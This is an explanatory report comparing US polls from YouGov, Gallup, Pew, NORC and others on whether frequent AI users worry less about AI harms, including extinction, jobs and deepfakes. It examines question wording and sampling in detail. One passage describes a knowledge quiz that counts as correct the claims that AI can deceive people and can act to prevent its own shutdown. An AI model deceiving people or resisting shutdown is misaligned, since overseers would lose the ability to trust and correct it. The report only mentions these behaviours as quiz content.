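# Do Americans Who Use AI Worry Less About It? Evidence from YouGov, Gallup and Other US Polls

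## How do the polls measure AI use and AI worry, and how much does wording matter?

American pollsters have regularly surveyed the public about artificial intelligence (AI) since early 2023, a few months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. Many surveys ask both how often people use AI and what they fear from it, which makes it possible to compare users with non-users. Frequent users seem much less worried than other people when asked whether AI will be good or bad overall, but on several more specific questions they seem about as worried as everyone else, or more so.

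In a single survey, heavy AI users can be less worried than non-users on one question and about equally worried on another. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the answers of 1,320 adults from June and July 2026. It found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. When asked about personal privacy and data security, 68% of non-users and 69% of heavy users expected a negative impact.

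### Samples, weights and margins of error

Those figures come from a crosstab, a table that breaks down a poll's answers by group of respondents. A crosstab's reliability depends on where the respondents came from and how many are in each group.

Annenberg, Gallup and the Pew Research Center use probability panels, whose members the pollster picked at random and invited to join. Gallup (2025), for instance, finds members by dialling random telephone numbers and sampling postal addresses. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. People sign up to take surveys, and YouGov selects a sample of them that resembles the population.

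Pollsters then weight the answers so that people from underrepresented groups count for more. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adult citizens in late March and early April 2026, the weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent could count about a hundred times as much as another. YouGov weights by gender, age, race, education, region, past votes, party and voter registration, but not by AI use. If people who join online panels use AI more than other people do, the weights correct for this only to the extent that AI use correlates with the traits YouGov weights by.

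Even a perfect sample leaves chance variation. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

margin = 1.96 × √( *d* × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *d*, the design effect, is the penalty for unequal weights (it equals 1 if everyone counts the same). Annenberg's design effect was 1.67, which gives about ±3.5 points for the full 1,320 at *p* = 50%. But only 253 of them were non-users. With the same design effect, the margin for that group is about ±8 points, and for the 483 heavy users it is nearly ±6. The difference between the two groups has a margin of its own, the square root of the two squares added together, or about 10 points. A gap of 25 points is far outside that, and a gap of one point is no gap at all. For an opt-in panel the formula is more of a convention, since nobody drew the members at random.

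YouGov's published tables for *Views on AI* (2023), conducted in June of that year, and for the 2026 survey break the answers down by gender, age, race, party, income and region, but not by AI use. YouGov's comparisons of users with non-users therefore come from its articles, which report only a few figures. Its article on an April 2023 poll of 1,000 people compares those who never use AI tools with those who use them somewhat or very often, but doesn't give the size of either group. If the frequent users made up a fifth of the sample, as weekly users did two months later, their margin of error was about ±7 points before accounting for weighting.

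### What counts as using AI

Pollsters have asked whether people have ever used a chatbot, whether they use "AI tools" every week, and whether they use generative AI (systems that produce text or images) every day. From here on, "weekly user" means someone who tells a pollster they use AI tools at least once a week.

These questions pick out very different groups. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026 and 24% used them daily. About six weeks later, YouGov found that 37% were weekly users of AI tools. But in an early March poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) used a scale without frequencies, and only 22% said they used AI regularly, while another 43% said they had used it but not regularly. Many weekly users seem not to think of themselves as regular users.

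The share of non-users varies just as much. It is half the country by Pew's question about chatbots, a quarter by YouGov's question about tools, and a fifth by Annenberg's question, which also covers "interacting" with AI. Some polls count occasional users as users and others count them as non-users, so the gap between the two groups may be larger or smaller depending on the definition.

Changes over time are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but Pew changed the question in between. The earlier version asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and Pew asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. In 2026, Gottfried and colleagues reported the share who "ever use" them. The old wording should have counted people who tried a chatbot once and stopped, so the change may well hide some of the growth,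 but nobody can say how much it affected the 16-point rise.

People also do not always know when they are using AI. In a late 2024 survey by Gallup and Telescope, an organisation that backs technology projects, only 36% of adults said they had used a product with AI in it during the past week. When asked about six common products that contain AI, 99% had used at least one. Gallup defined frequent users as people who had used five or six of these products that week, so the group could include people who believe they never use AI. In a milder example from Pew's survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, so at least 11% read them without using chatbots. In June 2023, 17% of YouGov's respondents were not sure how often they used AI tools.

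Knowledge is a separate measure of exposure to AI. Polls either ask people to rate their own knowledge or test it with factual questions, and the two methods can give different results. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey, 62% said they understood what AI is a great deal or a fair amount. When YouGov (2026) asked what "LLM" stands for (large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots), 34% of the public and 41% of daily AI users answered correctly. That question tests knowledge of a single term, whereas the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, scored adults on several questions about what AI can do.

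### What counts as worry

The broadest measure is the general-harm question, which asks whether AI will be good or bad for society without naming a particular harm. The results depend heavily on which answers are offered. Gallup (2026) let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% chose more harm. Quinnipiac University (2026) reported no such middle answer in its March poll, and 55% expected more harm than good, though it asked about people's day-to-day lives rather than society. Gallup has also asked people to choose between two statements about AI, with no middle option.

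Two YouGov polls taken less than a month apart show the effect of wording more clearly. In early March 2026, YouGov let people describe AI's effects on society as "entirely" or "mostly" positive or negative, or as "equally positive and negative". 47% chose a negative answer and 16% a positive one. At the end of the month, the choices were "very" or "somewhat" positive or negative, or "neither". The negative share barely changed, at 46%, but the positive share was 31%. It seems unlikely that the number of optimists nearly doubled in three weeks. "Somewhat positive" is easier to agree to than "mostly positive", and people with mixed feelings could no longer choose "equally positive and negative".

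The way a pollster describes AI may also affect the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of respondents expected more good than harm. That April, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked a similar question without that description for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and 48% expected more good than harm. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, they call this their largest departure from earlier polls and suspect that the description explains it. But they also offered more answer options and used a different kind of sample, so the cause is uncertain.

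Other questions name an outcome, such as job losses, fake videos or human extinction, and ask how concerned people are about it. Still others ask how likely the outcome is. YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. We call this the extinction question.

### The extinction question, asked twice

YouGov (2023) first asked the extinction question on 3 April 2023. Of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov had already asked them whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development. The pause question mentioned an open letter by more than 1,000 technology leaders and cited their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity".

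Critics objected that the earlier questions had primed people and that the wording assumed AI could end humanity, so YouGov ran a second poll from 7 to 11 April to address these objections. It dropped the question on intelligence and moved the question about a pause to after those about extinction. It asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, then about AI alongside eight other possible causes. Respondents could call extinction by AI impossible, and only those who did not were asked how concerned they were. 10% called it impossible. The other answers hardly changed, with 18% of all respondents very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, the same 46% total as in the first poll.

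This is decent evidence that the 46% was not just a product of question order, but it is weaker than it looks because YouGov changed several things at once. Adding an option for people who thought the outcome impossible should have lowered concern, while asking a series of questions about the end of the world may have raised it. These effects could have cancelled out, leaving the total unchanged.

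In the second poll, YouGov randomly assigned respondents to a bare question about the pause, the original wording, or a version that added the critics' case. Support was 57%, 61% and 60%, respectively. With about 333 people per version, differences this small could be due to chance. Support under the original wording had been 69% in the first poll, 8 points higher than in the second and a larger gap than any among the three versions. This may be due to the order of the questions or to the first poll's timing, soon after the open letter.

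Several of the nine causes listed drew more concern than AI (46%). Nuclear weapons and world war ranked highest, with 66% of respondents at least somewhat concerned that each could end humanity, followed by a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). An act of God came just below AI at 42%, and 25% were concerned about an alien invasion.

### From 4% to 76%

Questions in other formats have given very different figures for what seems to be the same fear. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults through Prolific, an online pool of survey-takers, and used a statistical model to project their answers onto the population. It asked how likely extinction was within fixed periods, then asked people to pick the single most likely cause from a short list. In August 2025, YouGov let people pick up to three causes from a list of eleven. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New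 Institute Launches* reports a survey of 1,001 voters that YouGov conducted for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in July 2023.

| Poll | What people had to judge | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, July 2023 | Whether AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | 76% said it could |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned they were that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
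| YouGov, April 2023 | How likely AI is to end the human race, with no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | How likely this is within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% picked AI |
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | How likely extinction by AI is within 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more |
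| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | The single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% picked AI |

Question wording and format explain most of this spread. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can honestly say yes to a "could eventually" question, which covers any possibility at any date. A time limit removes the yes answers of people who have the distant future in mind. A pick list measures how threats rank against each other, so someone who takes AI seriously but fears nuclear war more will never choose AI if only one choice is allowed. Nuclear war took 42% of the choices in Rethink Priorities' poll. Changes in opinion do not explain the low figure for August 2025, since YouGov (2025) recorded a rise in extinction concern after March of that year.

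The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute also has a stake in its result, since it is an advocacy group that openly says it wants to use polling to press lawmakers to act. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys from that year, points this out. This is a reason to read the wording closely, but not to discard the poll, because YouGov did the fieldwork and 76% is a believable result for such an undemanding question.

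Asking people for a number does not give a single clear measure of AI worry. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, the median 15% and the most common answer about 1%, so a headline could report any of three very different figures. AI Impacts notes that another survey found a median of 1%, and argues that people's true beliefs must lie well below 15% because they see several other risks as bigger. This argument is suggestive but not conclusive, since someone who gives AI 15% could give nuclear war 40%. AI Impacts also makes the more modest point that many people have no settled number in mind, which seems right.

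Polls can get different results even when they ask about the same statement. In the spring of 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll in early June, 55% agreed with it, 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. In a Rethink Priorities poll the same week, 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Among people who took a side, however, agreement was higher in YouGov's poll (75%) than in Rethink Priorities' (69%). The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute reported 70% agreement among voters that July.

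### What "concerned" means

Elsey and Moss raise a more basic objection to the extinction question. A person who answers "very concerned" may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. Almost anyone could be "very concerned" in the second sense while thinking extinction very unlikely.

YouGov's own figures support this. In the second April poll, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Some believers may expect such an end without dreading it. For AI the two shares were close, at 44% and 46%, though the same people did not necessarily give both answers. Naming a cause also raises concern. Early in the poll, 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all, but later 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. If "concerned" simply meant "thinks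 it likely", the figure for nuclear weapons should not be higher, because extinction by nuclear weapons is one kind of extinction. Similarly, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, compared with 45% for AI in its spring 2026 survey, though that difference is small enough to be chance.

Elsey and Moss asked people how much they worried in daily life about any kind of negative effect from AI, and only 28% worried a fair amount or more. In the same month, 46% told YouGov that they were concerned about extinction, so many of them probably didn't worry about it much from day to day.

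### Does wording change the gap?

Nearly all of these comparisons are about the overall level of worry. Few polls, if any, have tested whether wording changes the gap between users and non-users. A different wording could raise worry by ten points in both groups and leave the gap unchanged, or it could affect only one group's answers. Daily users and people who have never opened a chatbot may also mean different things by "concerned", or even by "AI".

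YouGov's experiment on an AI pause comes closest to testing whether wording changes the link between AI use and worry. YouGov reports that, with all three wordings, people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause, more likely to oppose one, and much less likely to be unsure. But the article gives no figures for this pattern, and each wording went to only a third of the 1,000 respondents, so few frequent users answered each version.

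Offering a "not sure" option can narrow or widen the gap in worry between AI users and non-users, because non-users choose it far more often. In Annenberg's survey of February and March 2026, 46% of non-users and 34% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, a gap of 12 points. But 23% of non-users were not sure, compared with 5% of heavy users. Among people who gave an opinion, 60% of non-users and 36% of heavy users expected a negative impact, a gap of 24 points.

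## Do people who use AI more expect less harm from it?

Frequent users are much more optimistic than other people when pollsters ask about AI as a whole. In March 2025, YouGov asked 1,132 adult citizens what effect AI would have on society and on their own lives, and how much they trusted it. Weekly users, 28% of the sample, gave very different answers from everyone else.

| YouGov, March 2025 | Weekly users | Everyone else |
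|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive effect on society | 56% | 19% |
| Expect a negative effect on society | 17% | 50% |
| Expect a positive effect on their own life | 62% | 13% |
| Expect a negative effect on their own life | 10% | 36% |
| Trust AI to provide accurate information | 82% | 35% |
| Trust AI to make unbiased decisions | 68% | 22% |
| Trust AI to make ethical decisions | 55% | 11% |

The sample included about 320 weekly users, too many for chance to explain gaps of 26 to 49 points. But "everyone else" mixes the 31% of Americans who had never used AI tools with the 28% who used them less than once a week and a smaller number who reported neither.

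Among weekly users, 56% thought AI was likely to become more intelligent than people, compared with 43% of everyone else, so weekly users' optimism doesn't seem to come from a low opinion of what AI can do.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) separates the groups that YouGov combined. In November 2025 NORC, a research organisation that runs a probability panel, asked 1,090 adults whether AI would make American society better, worse or not much different over the next 20 years.

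| Personal use of AI (NORC, November 2025) | Better | Not much difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 66% | 3% | 31% |
| Weekly but not daily | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Occasional | 30% | 7% | 63% |
| Never | 19% | 16% | 65% |

Occasional users were almost as likely as people who never used AI to expect a worse society. The big drop is between occasional and regular users, so the size of the gap depends heavily on who counts as a user. About 48% of all users expected a worse society, 17 points below the figure for people who never used AI. The gap between daily users and people who never used AI was twice as large.

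When NORC's respondents are grouped as YouGov grouped its own, about 38% of weekly users and 64% of everyone else expect a worse society, a gap of 26 points compared with 33 in YouGov's poll. The polls differ in wording and date, but the large gap is clearly not just a result of using opt-in panels. NORC had found much the same pattern in August 2025, when 34% of daily users and 61% of people who never used AI expected a worse society.

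Frequent users look less positive in a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of those who interacted with AI at least several times a day were more concerned than excited about its increased use in daily life, while only 16% were more excited than concerned. Among those who interacted with it least, the figures were 62% and 4%. Concern was therefore 20 points lower in the most frequent group, but that group still leaned towards concern.

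Pew's answer options explain part of the contrast with NORC, since 41% of the group that interacts with AI most often chose "equally concerned and excited". Pew also asked about "interacting" with AI, which can include AI that people didn't choose to use, such as the summaries above search results.

### Gallup's forced choice

In June 2025, Gallup asked people to choose between two descriptions of AI. In the first, AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which humans "will learn to use to improve their lives and society". In the second, AI is unlike earlier technologies and "threatens to harm humans and society". Overall, 49% chose each. But 71% of daily users of generative AI chose the first, compared with 35% of people who never used it.

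Each description combines a claim about how new AI is with a claim about whether it is harmful. There is no good answer for someone who thinks AI is both unprecedented and wonderful, or for someone who thinks it is one more technology that will do damage, as others have. In the same survey, 56% expected AI to have more impact on society than the internet, so some of the people who chose "just the latest" must have thought AI was unusually important. The 36-point gap therefore does not measure expected harm alone, although it is close to the gaps YouGov and NORC found with simpler questions.

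Gallup found smaller gaps for other kinds of AI. Users of virtual assistants such as Alexa and Siri were 27 points more likely than non-users to choose the optimistic description. The gap was about 20 points for personalised content, such as film recommendations, and for smart devices, such as robot vacuum cleaners.

One possible reason is that people who open a chatbot know they are choosing to use AI, while people who follow a film recommendation may not think about it. But Gallup may not have compared equivalent groups. For generative AI, it compared only daily users with people who never used it. It describes the other groups only as users and non-users, and if those include occasional users, that alone would make the gaps smaller.

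Age, gender and other personal characteristics made little difference to people's choice between the two descriptions. Gallup suggested that acceptance of AI may grow as more people use it, though a comparison at a single point in time can't show that using AI makes people more accepting of it.

### Heavy users in 2026

A more recent poll suggests that the divide remains wide, but provides less evidence about harm. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults conducted in late May 2026. On nearly every question, heavy users' answers differed from the national results by 20 to 40 points. The announcement defines heavy users as the 18% who used AI "several times a day", but also calls them "daily users", a term that could cover a larger group.

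Its comparisons are about trust and acceptance. For example, 43% of heavy users said they would be more likely to support a political candidate who used AI to write speeches, ads or posts, compared with 17% of all adults. The poll also asked whose judgment people would trust more on AI regulation, an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress. Heavy users preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%, while the public preferred their member of Congress by 34% to 26%. The share choosing their member of Congress was the same in both groups, but 40% of the public were unsure, compared with about 22% of heavy users.

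Washington AI Network is a forum for government, industry and others, and AI companies help sponsor its annual gala. The sponsorship isn't a strong reason to doubt the numbers, but the network chose which comparisons to publish and offers the full crosstabs only to journalists.

### Hearing about AI and knowing about it

People who have heard more about AI are more likely to expect benefits from it, but about as likely to expect harm. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults how much they had heard or read about AI. Of those who had heard a lot, 20% expected it to have a positive effect on society and 39% a negative one. Of those who had heard a little, 13% expected a positive effect and 41% a negative one. When asked about the effect on them personally, 29% of those who had heard a lot expected a positive one, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little, but 31%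 of both groups expected a negative one. People who had heard a lot were just less likely to be unsure.

Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows a similar pattern for self-rated knowledge. In this survey of 5,835 adults, conducted with Bentley University in April and May 2024, people who said they knew more about AI were generally less concerned about its effects. Yet the 9% who called themselves extremely knowledgeable were as likely as all adults to think AI did more harm than good (31% in both groups), though they were more likely to think it did more good than harm (22%, compared with 13% of all adults). Nearly seven in ten of them had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, compared with 77% of all adults.

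People who say they know a lot about AI can be more concerned about it than people who say they know little. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. These groups are small, at roughly 200 and 270 people, but a 19-point gap is more than chance would usually produce. Yet the people who claimed to know a great deal were slightly less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (54% against 61%) and much more likely to expect more good than harm (40% against 22%). It seems possible to be very concerned about AI and still expect to benefit from it.

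### Job loss

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but far fewer workers fear for their own. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, 70% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer job opportunities, while 30% of employed adults were at least somewhat concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. In June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

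The large polls don't show whether AI users are more worried than non-users about jobs in general. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share who expect fewer US jobs at 71%, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) puts it at 79%, but both report results by age and not by AI use.

Comparing age groups is a poor way to tell whether people who use AI expect less harm from it. Quinnipiac University found that 81% of Generation Z adults expected fewer job opportunities, more than any older generation, and one of its professors concluded that "AI fluency and optimism" were moving in opposite directions. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), a survey of 1,741 voters, likewise reports that younger voters use AI more than older ones and worry more about what it will do to the economy in the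 long run. But young people have other reasons to worry about jobs, such as being at the start of their careers. Among people of the same age, AI users could still worry less than non-users.

Pew did compare how users and non-users saw their own job prospects, in an October 2024 survey of 5,273 employed adults (Lin and Parker, 2025, *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*). It counted as AI users the 16% who did at least some of their work with AI. Of these users, 42% expected AI in the workplace to lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, compared with 30% of non-users. Users were also more likely to expect more opportunities, by 15% to 5%.

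On this question, users were more pessimistic than non-users, the reverse of what polls find for AI as a whole. But much of the 12-point gap arises because 21% of non-users had not heard of AI use in the workplace and so expressed no view about its effects. Excluding them raises the share of non-users who expected fewer opportunities from 30% to about 38%, only 4 points below users, and a gap that small could well be chance. The difference in optimism is more robust, at 15% of users to about 6% of the remaining non-users. The safest reading is that workers who used AI were at least as likely as others to expect it to hurt their prospects, and more likely to expect it to help.

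This result is also old for such a fast-moving subject. In March 2026, 32% of employed adults told Quinnipiac University that they were using AI to help them do their job. People who have started using it since 2024 may see their prospects differently from the early users.

Quinnipiac didn't publish job worries by AI use, but its results by occupation give some indirect evidence. White-collar workers were much more likely than blue-collar workers to use AI in their jobs (49% against 18%). They were also more likely to be concerned about their own job becoming obsolete (32% against 22%), and fewer of them were not concerned at all (41% against 60%). Although the two groups differed about their own jobs, they barely differed about jobs in general (71% against 73%). Office workers may worry because AI can do more of their work, whether or not they use it themselves, so these results don't show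 that AI users are more worried.

### Deepfakes, scams and privacy

Misuse worries Americans at least as much as job loss does. In March 2025, 58% told YouGov they were very concerned about AI spreading deepfakes (fake video or audio recordings that look or sound real). The share was 53% for the erosion of privacy, 52% for political propaganda and 48% for the replacement of jobs. YouGov's article gives these figures for all adults but not separately for weekly users.

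Morning Consult's May 2026 poll found that 70% were concerned about deepfakes in that year's elections, but Washington AI Network, which published the poll, didn't break this result down by AI use. Verasight's *The Age of AI* (2025), a survey of 1,500 adults, found that more than half were extremely or very concerned about other people using AI in cyberattacks, but it didn't break this down by use either.

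Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked people to explain in their own words why AI was unsafe, and 14% mainly described malicious use, including scams and fraud. Another 8% described deepfakes or impersonation. Civiqs found that the most frequent users had very positive opinions of AI, but it didn't report how often those users raised scams or deepfakes.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people who are relaxed about AI in general can still have these worries. YouGov also asked people to pick words describing how they felt about advances in AI, and 47% picked "concerned". Of those, 75% were very concerned about deepfakes. Since 58% of all respondents were very concerned about deepfakes, about 43% of those who did not pick "concerned" must have been too.

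Annenberg's direct comparison of heavy AI users and non-users, from the summer of 2026, shows no gap on privacy. A July 2025 YouGov poll of 1,500 adults is consistent with this, although it compared frequent users with all users rather than with non-users. In that poll, 49% of all AI users cited privacy and data security as a concern, as did 49% of "avid" users, who used AI at least three times a week. The two groups were also close on a broad item about ethics that included bias, misinformation and plagiarism (45% of all users, 43% of avid users).

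The same YouGov poll found that avid users trusted AI more but were no less concerned about its accuracy. Among avid users, 82% trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 69% of all users, and 63% cited accuracy as a concern, compared with 59% of all users. The figures for all users include avid users; among the other users, about 63% trusted AI and 57% cited accuracy. The poll had only about 240 avid users, so the difference on accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in trust is too large for that. People who rely on AI more may notice more of its mistakes or have more to lose from them.

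These results suggest a reason frequent users can be much more optimistic about AI overall without being less worried about particular harms. People answering a general question about harm have to weigh the good against the bad, and those who use AI every day may see more good. Someone who saves hours a week with a chatbot can fear deepfakes as much as anyone and still expect AI to improve society. The results on privacy and workers' own prospects fit this explanation, but they cover only two harms, with one direct comparison for each. YouGov could test the explanation further with existing data, because in March 2025 it asked the same people how often they used AI and how concerned they were about 15 specific harms.

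## Are users and well-informed people more or less worried about extinction?

People who say they know a great deal about AI seem more worried than others that it will end the human race. In a late 2024 YouGov poll of 1,110 adult citizens, 36% overall were very or somewhat concerned about this, compared with 49% of those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI.

That group made up 12% of the sample, or about 133 people. About 34% of the other respondents were concerned, a gap of 15 points. The margin of error on that gap is roughly 12 points after allowing for weighting, so chance probably doesn't explain it, but plausibly could. YouGov's article breaks down answers by knowledge only for this question, and writers tend to report the subgroup differences that stand out, which makes a fluke somewhat more likely.

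Some of the gap may also come from people without an opinion. In March 2025, about 14% of YouGov's respondents took no position on the extinction question. If the share was the same in late 2024, and none of these people claimed to know a great deal, then about 41% of those who claimed to know less and had an opinion were concerned, and the gap shrinks to 8 points.

In any case, this result divides people by self-rated knowledge, so it can't show whether people who use AI often worry more.

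### The extinction question by AI use

YouGov seems to have published responses to the extinction question by AI use only once, from the second of its April 2023 polls. In that poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Gallup and YouGov later found the opposite pattern on general harm, with frequent users more optimistic.

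The 26-point gap is too large to be plausibly explained by chance. If frequent users were a fifth of the sample and people who had never used AI were half of it, the gap's margin of error would be about 8 points before weighting.

Frequent users and people who never used AI were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not simply more likely to say they were concerned about any threat. But people who never used AI were also less concerned about some other causes of extinction, and age could produce that pattern. Among adults under 30, 60% feared extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those 65 and older, while concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age. If frequent users were simply younger, they would therefore appear more worried about AI but no more worried about nuclear war.

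Age probably explains only part of the gap, though. In March 2025, half of adults under 30 were weekly users, compared with 23% of older adults, so about a third of weekly users were under 30. If the mix was similar in 2023, age alone would have put concern among frequent users at around 50%, well below 63%. Another possibility is that people who took up AI tools within months of ChatGPT's release were also following the news about AI, which was full of warnings that spring.

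The bigger problem is that the result is old. AI users are now a much larger and more ordinary group than they were in April 2023, and more recent polls don't fill the gap:

- YouGov found that overall concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. Its articles on both surveys give weekly users' views on society, but not on extinction.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center splits its 2026 results by use but didn't ask about extinction.
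- The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) covers a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, of whom 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. The tables break this down by age, sex, race, education and politics, but not by use. Older voters agreed more often than younger ones (89% of those 65 and older, 77% of those under 35), so the age pattern of 2023 doesn't hold for every question about catastrophe.

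The overall level of worry may also have changed a lot. In September 2026, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac University that they were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, though its question differed from YouGov's. The gap between users and non-users may not have stayed the same.

### Quiz scores and superhuman AI

People who do better on knowledge tests also tend to take extinction more seriously. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the polling firm's survey of 2,000 adults, conducted in late September and early October 2025. The survey's sponsor, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, has a clear position on the issue, and its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents the results as a "clear mandate" for policymakers to proceed cautiously.

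The survey included a 16-item quiz on what AI can do. For each ability, people said whether AI already has it, will gain it within some number of years, or never will. Most knew that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Fewer than half knew it can deceive people, and even fewer knew it can act to prevent its own shutdown. The 24% who got at least 12 right counted as high scorers, the 61% with 8 to 11 as moderate, and the 15% with 7 or fewer as low.

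Respondents also read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best human performance on almost every mental task. The description mentioned the enormous benefits supporters expect and the extreme risks critics fear. Respondents then rated possible benefits as reasons to build it and possible risks as reasons not to.

| Share calling it a good reason | High scorers | Moderate | Low scorers |
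|---|---|---|---|
| **Not to build:** potential extinction of humanity | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| **Not to build:** AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| **Not to build:** concentration of power | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| **To build:** abundance and an end to scarcity | 71% | 67% | 54% |
| **To build:** solving all major scientific challenges | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| **To build:** ending disease, ageing and death | 55% | 60% | 55% |

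The 31-point gap on extinction is far larger than chance would produce with about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers. But the question doesn't measure worry directly, since someone could think extinction almost impossible and still call it an excellent reason not to build a machine. The survey also asked how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards, and 67% of high scorers thought this very likely, compared with 52% of moderate and 30% of low scorers.

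### Daily users and self-described experts

Heavy users and people who call themselves experts differ from people who scored high on the quiz. When Bryson Gillette asked about approaches to developing advanced AI, support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI or machine learning (52%) and people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge (46%). Daily users, tech workers and people who scored low on the quiz came next, at 39% each.

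Respondents could support more than one approach, and the three most popular among daily users all involved regulation. So the 39% includes people who would accept several different policies, and perhaps some who would agree with any policy they are asked about.

Self-described experts also made forecasts like those of low scorers. Bryson Gillette asked whether anything would prevent the development of AI that matches skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Among self-described experts, 25% thought something would, compared with 26% of low scorers and 8% of high scorers. Some self-described experts presumably overrate their knowledge. Others may have clicked through the survey carelessly, which could lead them to both claim expertise and fail the quiz.

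None of this shows that daily users fear extinction less. Bryson Gillette published the extinction answers by quiz score but not by AI use, and people can fear extinction without wanting strict limits on development. For example, frequent AI users in YouGov's April 2023 polling were both more worried about extinction and more likely to oppose a pause.

Daily users and high scorers can differ this much because how often people use AI is only weakly related to how much they know about what it can do. Bryson Gillette found similar levels of use in all three score groups, although low scorers were more likely never to have used AI tools (29%). *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers report on 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026, found that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But daily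 users averaged only 49% correct when judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, compared with 48% for all adults.

Those scores warrant some caution because random guessing would get about half of such statements right. The test may have been too hard to separate people who know about AI from people who don't. Still, daily users were more confident but did not give better answers.

### How much of the link comes from the quiz itself?

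Part of the link between quiz scores and worry about extinction comes from the quiz itself. People earned points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and resist shutdown, abilities that make loss of control seem plausible. Someone who already fears AI is likely to answer yes to both without knowing the evidence. These two points out of 16 can only change the group of people near a cut-off, but that could be a lot of people, because 61% of the sample scored within a band four points wide.

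The other items have a broader version of this problem. People who tend to believe AI can already do most things would get a point for each ability it really has, so a high score partly reflects a high opinion of what AI can do.

Low scorers were also less likely to endorse almost anything. For superhuman AI, their endorsement rates averaged 25 points lower than high scorers' on the six risks and 8 points lower on the six benefits. For expert-level AI, the average gaps were 18 and 11 points. If the gap on benefits reflects low scorers' greater reluctance to call anything a good reason, subtracting it leaves a gap on risks of about 17 points for superhuman AI and about 7 for expert-level AI. This correction is crude, but it suggests that the headline gaps are too large.

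The answer scale may also have confused people. Overall, 23% called potential extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. A few may think extinction is far-fetched, but others could easily have skimmed the question and chosen "very bad" because extinction would be very bad. If low scorers misread it more often, their true level of concern is higher than 48%.

Even together, these allowances are unlikely to explain the whole 31-point gap. The survey is fair evidence that people who know more about what AI can do take the risk of extinction somewhat more seriously, but it doesn't show that learning about AI made them do so.

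### Studies of knowledge and concern

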